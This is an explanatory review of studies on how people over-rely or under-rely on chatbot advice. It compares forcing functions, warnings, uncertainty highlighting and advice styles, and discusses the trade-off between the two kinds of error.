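Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions in AI-assisted writing, where people have to judge a long draft rather than a single answer. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had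 to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the "what if" group accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed reliably from people who had no prompts. The assumptions group also doubted the fewest sound drafts, but none of the differences in under-reliance were significant. The paper's abstract says that prompts about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is too strong because the study found no clear improvement over having no prompts.

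The paper's adjusted analysis makes the result harder to interpret. It puts the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results, with the assumptions group least accurate. It also shows people as more accurate on tasks with errors, while the raw results show them as less accurate. The most likely explanation is that right and wrong judgements were coded the wrong way round in the model. If so, the surprising finding that open-minded thinkers gave less accurate feedback would also be reversed.

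People may have found more errors with the questions about assumptions because those questions drew their attention to the right details, rather than because of the kind of thinking they required. GPT-4o wrote the questions about assumptions specifically for each step of the plan, while the "what if" questions followed a template. The extra thinking didn't make the tasks feel reliably harder overall, though people rated doing both exercises as more mentally demanding than identifying assumptions alone.

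### Warnings, highlighting and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three simpler changes to a chatbot's advice and measured over-reliance and under-reliance separately. In the study, 400 US adults each answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

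One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it and adapt it to their problem. A third saw advice with the words the model was less certain of highlighted in red or pink. The last group got an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. The table shows the results for logic questions on which participants' first answers differed from the advice. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from ordinary advice.

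| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Unstated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| Rejected right advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Discrimination (d′), from these rates | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Highlighting and unstated answers reduced over-reliance, but people who saw them also seemed to reject more correct advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between accepting correct advice and accepting wrong advice. This is surprising because the same disclaimer appeared under every piece of advice, so it gave no clue about which advice was wrong. The result (p = .04) may well be due to chance, given that there were three changes, two tasks and several measures. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy.

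In the jar task, the disclaimer made no reliable difference to this balance. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, leaving out the final estimate reduced over-reliance from 85% to 57% but raised under-reliance from 9% to 33%. Relative to the time they spent on their first answer, people who had to calculate the estimate themselves also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw the estimate stated. Some of them probably decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

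Other evidence on warnings is discouraging. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three cases, each deliberately ambiguous between two diagnoses, then showed them advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses when the advice came with a prominent warning and 15.3% when it didn't. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A warning also had little room to reduce reliance because these students rarely followed the advice, whereas participants in the logic task followed wrong advice more than half the time. Because both diagnoses were defensible, the trial couldn't measure whether students were right to take the advice, only how often they took it.

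TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a research review similarly described warnings on the chatbots that organizations offer to customers and staff as a possibly weak safeguard. Bo and colleagues expect even a useful disclaimer to lose its effect with repetition, as people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. They suggest showing a warning only when errors are particularly likely, which would also help people choose which answers to check.

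The style of the advice may matter too. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) had 98 people judge 40 factual claims with optional advice in eight styles, including direct statements of the evidence, step-by-step reasoning and Socratic questions. Step-by-step reasoning and direct statements were associated with the largest gains in accuracy, but people most liked a style that offered plausible but tangential context. Each style was always paired with the same five claims, so some styles may have done better because their claims were easier. The two most successful styles also drew on correct evidence, so the study can't show whether step-by-step reasoning would help people reject wrong advice or make them more likely to believe it.

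### The trade-off

Raees and Papangelis describe the record as mixed. Among the studies they reviewed, they count seven with a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five with a negative one and six with no explicit effect. The positive group includes cognitive forcing and second opinions. Showing the AI's uncertainty and explaining its answers through examples or important features had no explicit effect. The negative group includes things like difficult tasks and poor first impressions, which nobody would introduce to improve reliance, so these counts don't give a success rate for interventions. They also note that researchers have paid more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance, so some interventions that appeared to succeed may have increased under-reliance without anyone measuring it.

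Whether reducing over-reliance is worth an increase in under-reliance depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Bo and colleagues' logic task, leaving the answer unstated made people 19 percentage points less likely to accept wrong advice and 8 points more likely to reject right advice. Suppose a person and a chatbot disagree on 100 questions, and the chatbot's advice is wrong on 50 of them. At these rates, leaving the answer unstated would prevent 9.5 mistakes and cause 4. If the advice were wrong on only 10 of the questions, it would prevent 1.9 mistakes and cause 7.2. It would reduce the total number of mistakes only if the advice were wrong in more than about 30 of the 100 disagreements.

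An interface that helps people use a poor chatbot can therefore make them worse at using a good one, even if they respond to the interface in the same way. Such an interface could still be worthwhile in medicine or law. In the example with ten wrong answers, it would do more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 3.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one. This calculation assumes that the 8-point rise in under-reliance is accurate, although the rise was not statistically significant on the logic questions.

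This trade-off can be avoided. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback led people to reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers and fewer of its right ones. Payment gave them a reason to look for errors, and feedback let them know how they were doing. The highlighted paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' large mazes, which gave people a way to find errors, also reduced over-reliance. A delay or a general warning mostly makes people more hesitant, so they tend to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

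Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing functions worked better for people who already enjoy thinking, so they could improve a team's average while leaving its least careful members almost unchanged. People's preferences are a poor guide to choosing a design. They disliked the designs that reduced over-reliance most and, in Sabouri and colleagues' study, preferred a style that was not among the most accurate. If an employer lets staff switch off forcing functions, the people who most dislike checking will probably do so.

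### Lasting skills and temporary prompts

People who have learned to check AI answers can do so with any chatbot, but an interface prompt works only in products that include it. The studies by Bo and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues tested people while the interface changes were in place, so they can't show whether anyone would have been more careful afterwards with an ordinary chatbot.

A temporary effect can still be useful. A hospital that controls its own software could require doctors to enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and keep that rule for years. The rule could work without making doctors better critical thinkers, though the hospital would need to make sure the step didn't become a formality. But if a doctor asked a public chatbot about her own symptoms at home, no such rule would apply, and she would have to depend on her own habits.

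Clerc and colleagues' study, which tested students two days after the lesson, is the best sign here that the effects of training can last. But two days is a short gap, and the students still had the chatbot during the test. Rani and colleagues also found, using news items, that help from AI doesn't necessarily teach people to manage without it.

A better test would randomly assign people to practise finding errors in AI answers, to use an interface with prompts, or to do neither. Researchers would measure everyone's critical thinking before and after, then have them judge a mix of right and wrong AI answers without prompts, once immediately and again some months later. If only the practice group still did better in the later test, and the people whose critical thinking had risen most had also improved most at judging answers, that would be good evidence for a lasting skill. It would not be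 conclusive, because those people might also have been the most motivated.
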